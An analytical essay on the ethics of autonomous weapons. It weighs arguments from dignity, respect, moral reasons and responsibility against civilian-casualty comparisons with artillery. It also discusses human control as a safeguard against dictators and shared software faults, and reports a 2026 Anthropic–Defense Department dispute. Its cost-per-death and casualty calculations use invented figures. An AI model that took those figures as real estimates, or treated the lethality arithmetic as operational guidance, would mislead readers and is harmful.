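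Selecting targets could also protect people. Aguirre concedes that an owner could fairly easily set such weapons never to target children or the wounded. Bogosian expects states with autonomous weapons to commit slightly less mass murder. He thinks the people who carried out the worst killings in history seldom objected, so replacing them with machines would change little, and machines wouldn't add rape or casual cruelty to the killing. He admits he has no special knowledge of that history. His argument also leaves out killings that never took place because a government couldn't find enough people to carry them out.

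### Killing as routine work

Selecting people to kill can go wrong without anyone planning a massacre. Renic and Schwarz argue that highly systematic killing degrades both the people it targets and the people who carry it out. They say that sorting people into fixed categories hides individual differences that might show someone is innocent, and that dividing the work into small technical tasks leaves those doing it with less sense of making a moral choice. They hold that autonomous weapons do both by design, because the software has to reduce a person to data before it can select them.

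Their historical evidence includes the American war in Vietnam, where commanders measured progress by counting enemy bodies. That gave troops a reason to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and almost any Vietnamese person in ordinary loose clothing could become a suspect. They also argue that the US drone programme began by targeting confirmed senior terrorists and that its standards fell as killing became routine. Barack Obama said the machinery had become "too easy" and that he had needed to remind those involved that it wasn't target practice.

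To explain how this happens, Renic and Schwarz use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken people's restraints against violence:

- Authorisation: people accept violence more readily when an authority orders or approves it. Renic and Schwarz think operators will defer to a computer in a similar way, because it seems neutral and they can't follow its calculations.
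- Routinisation: people concentrate on doing their own task properly, and the procedure gives them fewer occasions to ask whether the killing is right.
- Dehumanisation: people stop seeing the victim as a person to whom moral rules apply.

An operator might see a box drawn around a figure in a doorway and a score of 94 per cent, and have four seconds to object. Letting the attack go ahead could feel like a routine task.

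None of these historical cases involved autonomous weapons. Organisations killed this way with rifles and remotely operated drones, so the claim that autonomy will make such killing worse is an inference from how the software works. Renic and Schwarz say that they don't equate autonomous weapons with Nazi genocide. Schwarz has since gone further, writing in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" from armed forces that depend on AI.

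Bombardment is already systematic too. Bogosian describes how an observer requests artillery fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires. Each person does a job, and nobody stops to consider whether the killing as a whole is moral. Renic and Schwarz's argument therefore applies more to replacing infantry with robots than to replacing artillery. Robots could make killing at close range systematic in the same way, whereas a soldier would have had to look at the person he was about to shoot.

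### From small drones to weapons of mass destruction

Aguirre calls something a weapon of mass destruction if one person can use it to kill many people directly, without an army or much other support. He thinks that some autonomous weapons would easily qualify, and his example is a tiny flying drone that carries a bullet. He assumes that mass production brings the price down to $100, that half the drones kill someone, and that delivery doubles the cost. Each death then costs

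$$\frac{\$100}{0.5}\times 2=\$400,$$

and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million. He puts a single nuclear warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development.

His calculation gives a very different result for ground robots. At its 2007 price, a SWORDS robot would have to kill 500 people to bring the cost down to $400 per death, even if delivering it cost nothing. A newer robot might be much cheaper, but one that cost $10,000 would still have to kill 25 people.

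Ground robots also take up more space than small drones. When the World Economic Forum (2022) discussed small drones, a fully autonomous one had to be about 50 cm across to carry its computer and battery. Special low-power chips could shrink it to a few centimetres, and a million drones that size could fit in a shipping container. A 12-metre container holds only about a hundred ground robots that are a metre long and 60 cm wide and high.

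Stuart Russell, who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, makes the same distinction. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he says he is "not too worried" about vast swarms of autonomous tanks, because a new tank costs around $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city or kill everyone in it. He worries about small drones that a government could stockpile secretly or that terrorists could build. In a Future of Life Institute podcast with Russell as a guest, the argument about mass destruction also depends on the weapons being both numerous and small. Ground robots might be built in large numbers, but robots that small probably couldn't cross rubble.

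Critics doubt that even the drones would work as Aguirre describes. In 2020, drones costing about $100 could fly only around 100 metres, and those that could fly several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 km/h, a drone takes half an hour to reach someone 10 km away. By then the first explosions will have warned people to go indoors, where most probably are already, and the drones will soon run out of power. Building hundreds of thousands of them would also take a large industry, which a terrorist group doesn't have.

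Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that jamming, microwaves, nets, other drones and ordinary bullets can all stop small drones, and that a bigger threat would give people more reason to invest in these defences. Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* reports that Russell also expects countermeasures, but when asked whether anything would stop millions of drones, he said, "I feel like we don't want to find out."

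Most of these replies are even stronger against ground robots, because the robots are slower and a ditch can stop them. But waiting indoors is a much worse defence against a machine that can park outside for four days, and jamming does little to stop a robot that doesn't need a radio link.

### The price, endurance and numbers it would take

For ground robots to kill more people than the bombs they replace, an army needs enough of them, and each has to survive long enough to attack. If the army has a budget of $M$ and each robot costs $c$, carries out $a$ attacks before it is lost, and kills $k$ people per attack, the total number of deaths is

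$$D=\frac{M}{c}\times a\times k.$$

The table uses invented figures, a budget of $20 million and two deaths per attack.

| Price of one robot | Robots bought | Deaths if each attacks once | Deaths if each attacks five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| $20,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| $2,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

In the earlier example, twenty bombs killed 200 people. A hundred robots at the price of SWORDS would also kill 200 if each made one successful attack, and 1,000 if each made five. A robot that costs ten times as much would kill as many people for the same money if it survived ten times as many attacks.

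The larger numbers in the table are much less realistic. They assume that every robot keeps finding two people to kill, but after the first thousand deaths the survivors will have fled, blocked the stairs or started shooting back. The purchase price also leaves out transport, spare parts and mechanics. Ten thousand remotely operated robots attacking at once would need about ten thousand operators, so the bottom row depends on the robots being autonomous as well as cheap.

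For an attack lasting a few hours, a robot needs only enough power to reach people and get inside. To hold a district under siege, it has to stay for days or be relieved by others, and every trip to recharge gives the defenders another chance to destroy it. An army fighting a well-armed enemy might lose most of its robots before they found anyone. But if a town's defenders have already left, even slow and fairly expensive robots might last long enough to kill more people than the shelling did.

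## The view that killing without human control is wrong whatever the death toll

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if ground robots killed far fewer people than shells do. In *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a speaker says these weapons are horrifying because the machines have their own ideas about whom to harm, they don't know enough to be accurate, and humans have no role in the decision. Better engineering might fix the inaccuracy, but humans would still have no role. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) noted that opponents were relying more on objections that don't depend on what the technology can do.

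Philosophers and lawyers have given four main arguments that human control over killing matters in itself. To count as an independent objection, each must still hold if robots kill the same number of people as bombing or artillery would. An artillery shell can't recognise a person or decide anything, so anyone whose reason for rejecting robots applies equally to shells must either oppose artillery too or find some further difference.

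### Dignity

Christof Heyns, who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, and the philosopher Peter Asaro both appeal to human dignity, which here means the worth that every person has simply by being human. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes Asaro's demand for a ban for the sake of "human morality, dignity, justice, and law". Heyns's version, which Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, quotes and criticises, runs roughly like this:

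1. Nobody may treat a human being as a mere thing, with no value or only the value of a tool.
2. A person whom an autonomous weapon attacks is "reduced to being an object that has to be destroyed".
3. Attacking people with autonomous weapons therefore violates their dignity, even if they are fighters whom a soldier could lawfully have killed.

But if it violates your dignity to be killed by something that can't understand what your life is worth, then artillery shells have been violating people's dignity for centuries. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, describes the problem as violence by something without consciousness against someone who has it, but that description also fits a shell. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* makes the more general point that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a feature that is shared by all autonomous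 weapons, absent from all other weapons, and always in conflict with human dignity.

According to Zając, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher says in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016) that calling an action a violation of dignity only repeats that the action is wrong, and that people often use the word to express disgust or to end a discussion. Lim says in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) that asserting a threat to dignity without further argument assumes what has to be shown. On this view, Heyns needs to name a wrong done to people killed by robots but not to people killed by shells.

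A defender of this view might argue that the wrong lies in what happens before anyone dies. Bonnie Docherty, whom Zając also quotes, says that whoever takes a life must first "truly understand the value of a human life". The software that chooses whom a robot kills can't understand this, though a gunner can. Zając replies that very few soldiers in history have killed with that understanding, and that nobody could check whether they had it.

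Another, simpler reply is that the officer who sends the robot understands the value of life as well as the gunner does. The defender could distinguish them by requiring a person to decide on each particular victim. But a gunner who fires at map coordinates usually doesn't do that, so this stricter rule would condemn much bombardment too. At least one defender doesn't accept that result. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) published without endorsing, claims a human right "not to be killed on the decision of machines". It treats every weapon fired until now as one person deliberately using force on another, which would include a bomb dropped on a building full of strangers.

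The dignity argument still applies when a robot and a shell would kill the same number of people, because it concerns how an attacker treats the victims. It also doesn't depend on any law. But nobody has clearly shown why an officer who sends a robot treats its victims as objects while a gunner who fires a shell does not. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), Amanda Sharkey supports a ban but says the risk to dignity "is not the most compelling" reason for one.

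Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) makes the dignity argument more specific by reading dignity as a right not to be killed "arbitrarily, unaccountably, or otherwise inhumanely". But the argument then becomes three other objections. Zając replies to the objection about arbitrariness that a process which reliably picks lawful targets can't be arbitrary. The objection to unaccountable killing is the responsibility gap problem. As for inhumane deaths, Ethik und Militär's *Human dignity and autonomous robotics what is the problem* observes that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly and in misery, so a precise autonomous weapon might be an improvement.

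Critics also disagree about whose dignity is at stake. Birnbacher considers only civilians, because he thinks soldiers are "part of the game". Zając shares his doubts about the dignity arguments but disagrees on this point, arguing that soldiers keep some rights in war, such as the right not to be killed by treachery or in a needlessly painful way. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First*, are troubled by the suggestion that it is acceptable to attack fighters with autonomous weapons as long as civilians are unharmed. They want humans to make every life-and-death decision on the battlefield.

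Heyns also worries that robots built to meet the minimum standards of conduct couldn't rise above them, as a merciful soldier does. Zając thinks this is the only dignity argument that is both valid and distinct from other objections, though too weak to justify a ban. His example is the American general Ulysses Grant, who saw defeated Confederate troops crowding a bridge in 1865 and "had not the heart" to turn his artillery on them. Grant's men then had to fight those troops again, and for a week he worried that they would escape and become guerrillas. Mercy of this kind changes who dies, so the argument doesn't apply when the expected deaths are equal. Grant was also deciding whether to use artillery at all, and an officer can likewise decide not to use a robot. Neither a shell nor an autonomous robot will stop out of mercy once it is on its way.

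### Respect

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, looks for the missing element in the relation between the killer and the killed. He draws on Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to people must be compatible with treating them as persons. Sparrow builds the argument in these steps:

1. An attacker must stand in a relation to the people attacked that acknowledges them as persons.
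2. Telling fighters from civilians is part of that relation, because it means granting that someone might have a right not to be attacked.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no person stands in that relation to the target.
4. The attack is therefore disrespectful, however reliably the weapon tells fighters from civilians.

When a soldier watches a man at a well through a rifle scope and wonders whether he is a fighter, the soldier is already treating him as someone who may have a right to be left alone. A robot could correctly classify the same man without anyone having wondered about him.

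Sparrow raises the main objection himself. Unless the robot is a moral agent, we can think of it as a tool that an officer uses to kill people, and the relation of respect is then between the officer and those people. The officer doesn't know who they are, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates or lays a landmine. If a relation of respect is possible with those weapons, it should be possible with robots.

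Zając suspects that the relation is absent from almost all modern combat. He also asks why the victims of an invasion should need a personal relation with the invaders before they may fight back. That seems unfair to Nagel, whose idea doesn't require warmth or acquaintance. Defenders have to accept an invader's surrender, and Zając himself thinks they owe this to the invader.

One of Sparrow's replies is that the more complex the choices advocates say a robot can make, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out the officer's intentions. But he doesn't rely on this reply, because he thinks some weapons in development have no agency.

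He relies mainly on an analogy with corpses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes the victim no pain, but most people consider it a war crime because it expresses contempt for the person's humanity. Convention partly determines what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is much more fundamental. Similarly, he argues that sending a robot to kill someone insults that person's humanity if people widely regard it as an insult. An officer who uses a robot still stands in a relation of disrespect to the people it kills.

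The corpse example is a good reason to think that an act in war can be wrong without adding any harm. Sparrow's objection to robots is therefore independent of the harm they do, but it depends on how people see them. If people got used to robots, as they have got used to bombers, the disrespect might disappear. Sparrow admits that this makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", although he still thinks it justifies a treaty. He cites a survey that found strong hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, but the hostile respondents may simply expect robots to make mistakes.

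If killing in war requires the relation Nagel describes, then using mines, long-range missiles and unguided bombs could also be wrong. Sparrow acknowledges that people often feel uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, and that comparing robots with such weapons might increase their unease, but he doesn't call for a ban on artillery. He relies on convention, and most people don't see shelling as an insult to the enemy's humanity. But being used to shelling is a poor reason to prefer it to robots, especially if it kills more people.

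### Reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, locate the problem in the machine. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Whoever chooses to kill someone in war should do so for the right reasons, such as protecting people from an unjust attack.
2. A machine can't act for reasons, so it can't act for the right ones.
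3. An autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill.
4. There is therefore something wrong with letting it choose, even if it never makes a mistake.

Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule of war but is unmoved by any moral reason, and to a racist soldier who kills only lawful targets. Many people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if he killed exactly the people a decent soldier would have killed. Armies can't avoid recruiting a few sociopaths, but Purves and colleagues think sending large numbers of them into battle as a matter of policy would be quite different.

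Zając suspects the sociopathic soldier worries us because we expect him to break the rules eventually. He also separates the value of what the soldier does from the credit the soldier deserves for it. If a sociopath is helping to defend a country against invasion, telling him to stop would be strange, and the only other advice is to "keep doing what you have been doing, just feel differently about it". Ordinary soldiers often join up for money, adventure or family tradition, and a strict rule about motives would exclude most of them.

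This last point is less damaging than it looks, since a soldier who enlisted for the money can still hold fire because he sees a child, and he then acts for the right reason in the sense that matters here. But if the deaths are the same either way, the machine spares the child too, and the remaining difference is that the soldier understands why the child should be spared.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, reject the claim that the weapon chooses. They argue that machines can't be said to decide, choose or act, and only "execute processes". If that's right, the only real choice is the officer's, and the officer may have excellent reasons. A defender of the view can reply that the software still determines which of twelve people in a building will die, without anyone judging whether those people should. That's true,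 but if a shell hits the building, who dies depends on where each person happens to be standing. So the robot removes someone's judgement about the victim if it replaces a soldier, but often removes only luck if it replaces a shell.

Purves and colleagues don't think their objection applies to older weapons, because an ordinary mine doesn't choose whom to kill. They accept that it would apply to an improved mine that could tell soldiers from civilians, because that mine would choose without the right reasons. They would weigh this against the mine's being better at sparing civilians. Making a mine able to spare a child therefore creates a moral objection that didn't apply to the old mine, which would have killed the child. This result is still strange if the objection can be outweighed, though it is easier to accept.

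The argument still applies when the deaths are equal, and it doesn't depend on legal arrangements. Purves and colleagues also object that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a machine. Wood and Rebera similarly worry that a system could correctly identify enemy fighters but miss signs that they shouldn't be attacked. Both worries are reasonable, but unlike the first argument, they depend on who gets killed.

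### Responsibility

Andreas Matthias wrote about a "responsibility gap" in 2004, discussing learning machines in general. Sparrow made the best-known case against autonomous weapons on these grounds in 2007. As Müller restates it:

1. A war can be just only if someone is responsible for the serious wrongs done in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon wrongfully kills someone, the commander may only have used the equipment as ordered, the designers were asked to build something that acts without them, and nobody can sensibly blame or punish a machine.
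3. Some wrongful killings by autonomous weapons may therefore have no one responsible for them.
4. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Müller replies, in an argument he developed with Thomas Simpson, that we already accept responsibility gaps elsewhere. He imagines a bridge over a river that is usually 2 metres deep and hasn't exceeded 5 metres in 200 years. A flood raises the water to 8 metres, the bridge collapses and people die. If everyone took proper care, nobody is to blame, because making every bridge strong enough for such a flood would waste resources. Doctors also prescribe useful drugs knowing that a few patients will suffer serious side effects.

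Müller therefore wants regulators to set reliability standards for autonomous weapons. If they license a robot only for open country and an officer sends it into a block of flats, the officer is responsible for the deaths. If the manufacturer built it below the standard, the manufacturer is responsible. If both took due care, Müller would call a wrongful death an accident.

The analogy with bridges is imperfect because nobody builds a bridge to kill people, and those who risk crossing it also benefit from it. According to ICRAC's essay, a commander can't take responsibility in advance for attacks in circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate, and claiming to do so is "a mere pretense of responsibility". A law can name someone to punish without making the blame fair. For example, an absurd rule that sent the youngest officer on the base to prison for every robot error would still close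 the legal gap.

But laws can narrow the moral gap too, by requiring tests and limits that people can fairly be blamed for ignoring. Ignorance doesn't always create a gap either. Wood and Rebera point out that users of a system whose workings they can't inspect may not know what mistakes it could make or why. But sending such a weapon into an occupied building may itself be reckless, and then the sender is to blame. A true gap requires a wrongful death that careful people couldn't have foreseen or prevented.

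Two robots could each kill a civilian by mistake, one because its operator was careless and the other because of an error nobody could have foreseen. The death toll is the same, but nobody is to blame for the second death. This responsibility gap can therefore be an objection independent of the death toll, but only when testing, training and law are poor enough to leave one. Sparrow now suspects that his 2007 argument depends on a richer kind of autonomy than some of these weapons will have.

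Read strictly, Sparrow's 2007 argument would also rule out artillery. A faulty fuse can make a shell fall short and kill a family even when the factory and the gun crew did everything properly. Müller says that people already can't assign responsibility for many killings in war, and he concludes that weapons are unacceptable only if they produce such killings often. Crews who drop unguided bombs know that some will miss, so they are responsible for taking that risk even if they can't predict which house a bomb will hit. An officer who knows a robot's error rate is in much the same position. Sparrow's argument can separate robots from bombs only if a robot's error is more than a malfunction, which he now doubts.

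### Ten civilians against thirty

Suppose an army plans to attack fighters in a town. It can send an autonomous robot, which it expects to kill 10 civilians, or shell the area, which it expects to kill 30. Either attack would kill the same 20 fighters, and all the civilians killed would be bystanders near real targets. There are at least three views about how much the loss of human control should count.

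One version of this view is that armies must never use the robot. They could still call off the attack instead of shelling the town. If the military advantage is too small to justify 30 civilian deaths, the law forbids the shelling anyway, so the army loses an objective but the ban on robots causes no extra civilian deaths. But if the advantage is large enough, the shelling is lawful, and an army that follows the ban may kill 20 more civilians than the robot would have. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that insisting on human control might "preserve moral purity while permitting greater actual harm".

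People who believe in absolute prohibitions often say that we mustn't do wrong even to stop others from doing worse, so we mustn't torture a prisoner to prevent someone else's massacre. That defence doesn't work here, because the army that would use the robots is the same one that would otherwise do the shelling.

Sparrow distrusts the comparison for a different reason. He argues that an army can't excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by saying that other armies kill three, because the standard is that there should be no such killings. This would be a strong objection if the robot had mistaken the 10 civilians for fighters, but here they are bystanders, and the shelling kills more bystanders. If this standard rules out the robot, it rules out the shelling too, so it supports calling off the attack and gives no reason to prefer the shells.

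If 1,000 people live in the area, each faces on average a 1% chance of being killed if the army sends the robot and a 3% chance if it fires the shells. Nearly all of them would presumably choose the robot. Sparrow argues, about a similar choice between robots and soldiers, that consent under threat hardly justifies the attack. He is right, but if the army is going to attack anyway, it's hard to see how using the weapon that nearly all the residents would reject shows them more respect.

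ICRAC's essay comes close to an absolute position. It grants that a robot able to recognise armed people could be expected to harm fewer civilians than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the same building, but still calls for a ban. It makes an exception for automatic defences that shoot down incoming missiles and shells, as long as they protect people from an immediate threat and a human supervises them. If saving lives justifies that exception, the essay needs to explain why saving 20 civilians doesn't justify another. One possible answer is that air defences don't aim at people, but the essay's principle of human control also covers violence against machines. Another is that using robots against people would lead to humans losing all control of war, but this is a safeguard argument because it depends on later harm.

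On a more moderate view, losing human control is a serious reason against the robot that enough lives can outweigh. Purves and colleagues take this position, accepting that autonomous weapons could be justified if they made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. Let $e$ be the extra wrong of being killed by an autonomous weapon, measured as a fraction of how bad a civilian's death is. If only civilians suffer this wrong, the robot is the better choice when

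$$10(1+e)<30,\quad\text{so } e<2.$$

Someone who prefers the shelling must therefore think that being killed by an autonomous weapon makes a civilian's death more than three times as bad. If the fighters suffer the extra wrong as well, as Heyns and Rosert and Sauer would hold, then it applies to 30 people. The deaths of the fighters themselves are the same on both sides and cancel out, which leaves

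$$10+30e<30,\quad\text{so } e<\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The limit falls as the robot's advantage shrinks. The shelling is still expected to kill 30 civilians in each row of this table.

| Civilians the robot is expected to kill | Robot preferable if $e$ is below (civilians only) | Robot preferable if $e$ is below (fighters too) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 29 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

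Anyone who calls the reason weighty but says that lives can outweigh it needs some idea of how many lives, though some people will dislike putting a number on this. A value of two-thirds means that 30 killings by the robot add a wrong as grave as 20 civilian deaths. None of the four arguments seems strong enough to support that. They could more plausibly support a value of 0.1, which would matter only when the robot and the shelling are expected to kill nearly the same number of civilians, and forecasts are rarely accurate enough to distinguish 25 deaths from 30.

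Others give the loss of human control no weight, and would choose the robot even if it were expected to kill 29 civilians. Zając is close to this view, since he thinks following the laws of war already gives fighters all the recognition their lives are owed. This position is the simplest and the best for civilians in this example. It also implies that if the deaths were equal, it wouldn't matter whether a person or a program picked the victims. Anyone who thinks mutilating a corpse is wrong has reason to doubt this, because it assumes that an attacker can wrong someone only by adding to the harm.

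Even a small weight could matter if the army also has a remotely operated robot. Suppose its operator reacts more slowly than the autonomous robot, so the army expects it to kill 12 civilians instead of 10. If being killed by an autonomous weapon wrongs fighters and civilians alike, the remotely operated robot is preferable when $10+30e>12$, or when $e$ is above about 0.07. With $e$ at 0.1, it would be preferable even though the army expects it to kill two more civilians.

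## The view that human control matters as a safeguard

Someone who thinks losing human control over killing is not wrong in itself could still refuse to let an army have autonomous robots. In the earlier example, the army expected the robot to kill 10 civilians and the shelling to kill 30, so on this view the robot was the better weapon for that attack. But having the robots creates later risks that a casualty count for one battle doesn't include. An army that no longer needs many people's cooperation might do things those people would have stopped, and machines that share software might all go wrong at the same time.

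Because control matters here only for the lives it protects, people can weigh it against other lives. Suppose robots spare 20 civilians per attack and the army makes 50 such attacks a year, so they save 1,000 people a year. Suppose too that owning the robots adds a probability $p$ each year of a massacre or mass malfunction that kills 100,000. The robots then cost more lives than they save if

$$100{,}000\,p>1{,}000,\quad\text{so } p>1\%.$$

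These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of $p$. People who accept this reasoning can still disagree about whether $p$ is large enough to matter and how much of the risk human control would remove.

### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who fired

Killing on a large scale with ground forces has required many people, and some of those people refuse. On 11 March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, and killed dozens. The next morning the same soldiers refused to go out again and killed their commander. Much of the garrison joined them within two days, and the Tsar abdicated on 15 March.

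In February 1986, rebel soldiers held a military camp in Manila with huge crowds of civilians around it. A general loyal to President Ferdinand Marcos ordered a marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, to shell the camp. Balbas had howitzers and mortars within range, but he stalled by saying he was still positioning the guns, and he never fired. Marcos fled the country the next day.

Other soldiers did as they were told. At Amritsar in India on 13 April 1919, the British officer Reginald Dyer led 50 riflemen into a walled garden where thousands of people had gathered, and ordered his men to fire on the crowd without warning. They fired 1,650 rounds in about ten minutes, and there is no record that any of them refused. The official count was 379 dead, and Indian estimates were much higher.

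In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and a military court later imprisoned him. His army entered the city without him, and on the night of 3 June and the following morning, troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

Soldiers' refusal to kill is a real but unreliable check. The Petrograd soldiers refused only after a day of killing, and Xu's refusal didn't save the protesters because other officers were willing to take over. Refusal worked when a whole garrison refused, or when the one man who refused had the guns. Four famous cases can't show how often soldiers refuse. Bogosian's claim that the worst killers seldom objected fits Amritsar much better than Petrograd.

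The Manila case is relevant to the comparison with bombardment because Balbas's weapons were artillery. A gun crew may know nothing about the individuals it will hit, but it can still refuse to shell a crowd. The safeguard argument therefore offers a way to distinguish an autonomous robot from a shell, which was hard to do with the arguments about dignity. The difference is only one of degree, though, because bombardment also needs few people.

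A rough calculation shows how autonomy could make refusals less likely. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of everyone else. If a ruler sends 1,000 soldiers, about 100 will refuse, and everybody will notice. If five people supervise 1,000 autonomous robots, the chance that none of them refuses is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers copy one another and officers choose whom to send. At Amritsar, all 50 riflemen apparently fired, although the same calculation gives less than a 1% chance of that.

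### One fault in every machine

A thousand robots with identical software might all misread the same scene in the same way at the same moment, which soldiers don't do even when they share bad orders and bad training. Someone who broke into the robots' update system could also give them all new targets. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with a faulty update.

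Suppose an army has 1,000 robots, and each has a 1% chance every year of a fault that makes it attack the wrong people. If the faults are independent, about ten robots malfunction in a typical year, and the army soon learns of the problem. If all the robots share one fault, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 malfunction, and otherwise none do. The average is ten a year in both cases. But with the shared fault, the army has a 61% chance ($0.99^{50}$) of seeing no malfunctions for 50 years, so even decades of good results would be weak evidence that the robots were safe.

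An operator who has to approve every shot protects well against a fault of this kind, but less well against an intruder, who may take over the radio link that a remotely operated robot depends on. Armies can also protect themselves without an operator for each robot. They can run different software in different units, try each update on a few machines first, and fit an off switch that doesn't depend on the robot's own software. These measures take time and money, so an army in a hurry has a reason to skip them.

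### Rulers who don't need soldiers

*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, briefly makes the political argument that robots without emotions could become the tools of dictators, who could crack down on their own people "without fear their troops would turn on them". Human Rights Watch lists soldiers' compassion and leaders' reluctance to risk their own troops among the non-legal protections for civilians. It treats accountability mainly as a deterrent, but it also wants justice for victims, which would matter even if the casualties were equal.

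The fear that his troops might turn on him restrains a ruler even when nobody disobeys. He has to pay his soldiers, keep their officers loyal and avoid orders that might split the army. With an autonomous force, he would still need spare parts, technicians and a few supervisors, and some of these people might refuse to help. But there would be far fewer of them than soldiers, and he could watch them more closely.

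Better engineering doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because a robot that never malfunctions will carry out a massacre exactly as ordered. Arkin's ethical governor, the software that blocks unlawful attacks, would help only if the ruler couldn't change its list of prohibitions.

Soldiers who can refuse to shoot protesters can also overthrow an elected government, as Chile's armed forces did in 1973. Robots that obeyed only the lawful government would make such a coup harder, but they would also make it much harder to remove a president who ignored the next election.

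### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publicly disputed a version of this argument. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, and said the department must use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend.

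Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he said today's AI models weren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails they needed didn't exist yet. He had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

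The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post that it had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. He said the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Anthropic replied that the contract language it had received made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use, according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways* (2026). No US statute bans autonomous weapons in general, so a contract for all lawful uses wouldn't have held the department to Parnell's assurance.

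Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave a more practical reason. According to SecurityWeek, he said Anthropic had offered exceptions for particular systems as he raised them, but he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. His examples included a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond and a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are sleeping. In both cases, waiting for a person could lead to deaths. But these examples don't help much in deciding whether software should pick out people in a town.

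In a post on 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" (reproduced in Peacock, 2026, *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*). Amodei had already written that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) repeated that the company supported every lawful national security use apart from the two exceptions. Hegseth has a point that voters never chose Amodei to oversee the army. But refusing to supply a product for one purpose is different from controlling what the army does with everything else it owns.

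Neither of Anthropic's reasons is an independent objection. The reliability objection is about who gets killed and whether the weapon endangers its own side. Better software could fix that, which is why Amodei offered to help. David Mathers likewise commented below Hegseth's post that Anthropic wasn't objecting to killer robots "as a matter of principle". Mathers thought the company's position on surveillance was more principled. Amodei did call mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but made no such claim about autonomous weapons.

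Mathers left out oversight, which more reliable software wouldn't provide. In an interview broadcast by WBUR (2026), Amodei worried about a large army of drones or robots with no human soldiers "to make the decisions about who to target, who to shoot at". He asked for a conversation about who would oversee it. His worry is close to Human Rights Watch's fear about dictators. It treats human control as a safeguard, because enough oversight of some other kind would answer it. Someone who thinks a machine's decision to kill is wrong in itself would still object to perfectly reliable robots under perfect oversight, but nothing in Amodei's statements commits him to that objection.

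### The court cases

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let the department keep the company's products out of its contractors' work. Anthropic challenged both. In August a federal judge in California struck one designation down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind that designation is broader and, as the majority read it, doesn't require hostile intent.

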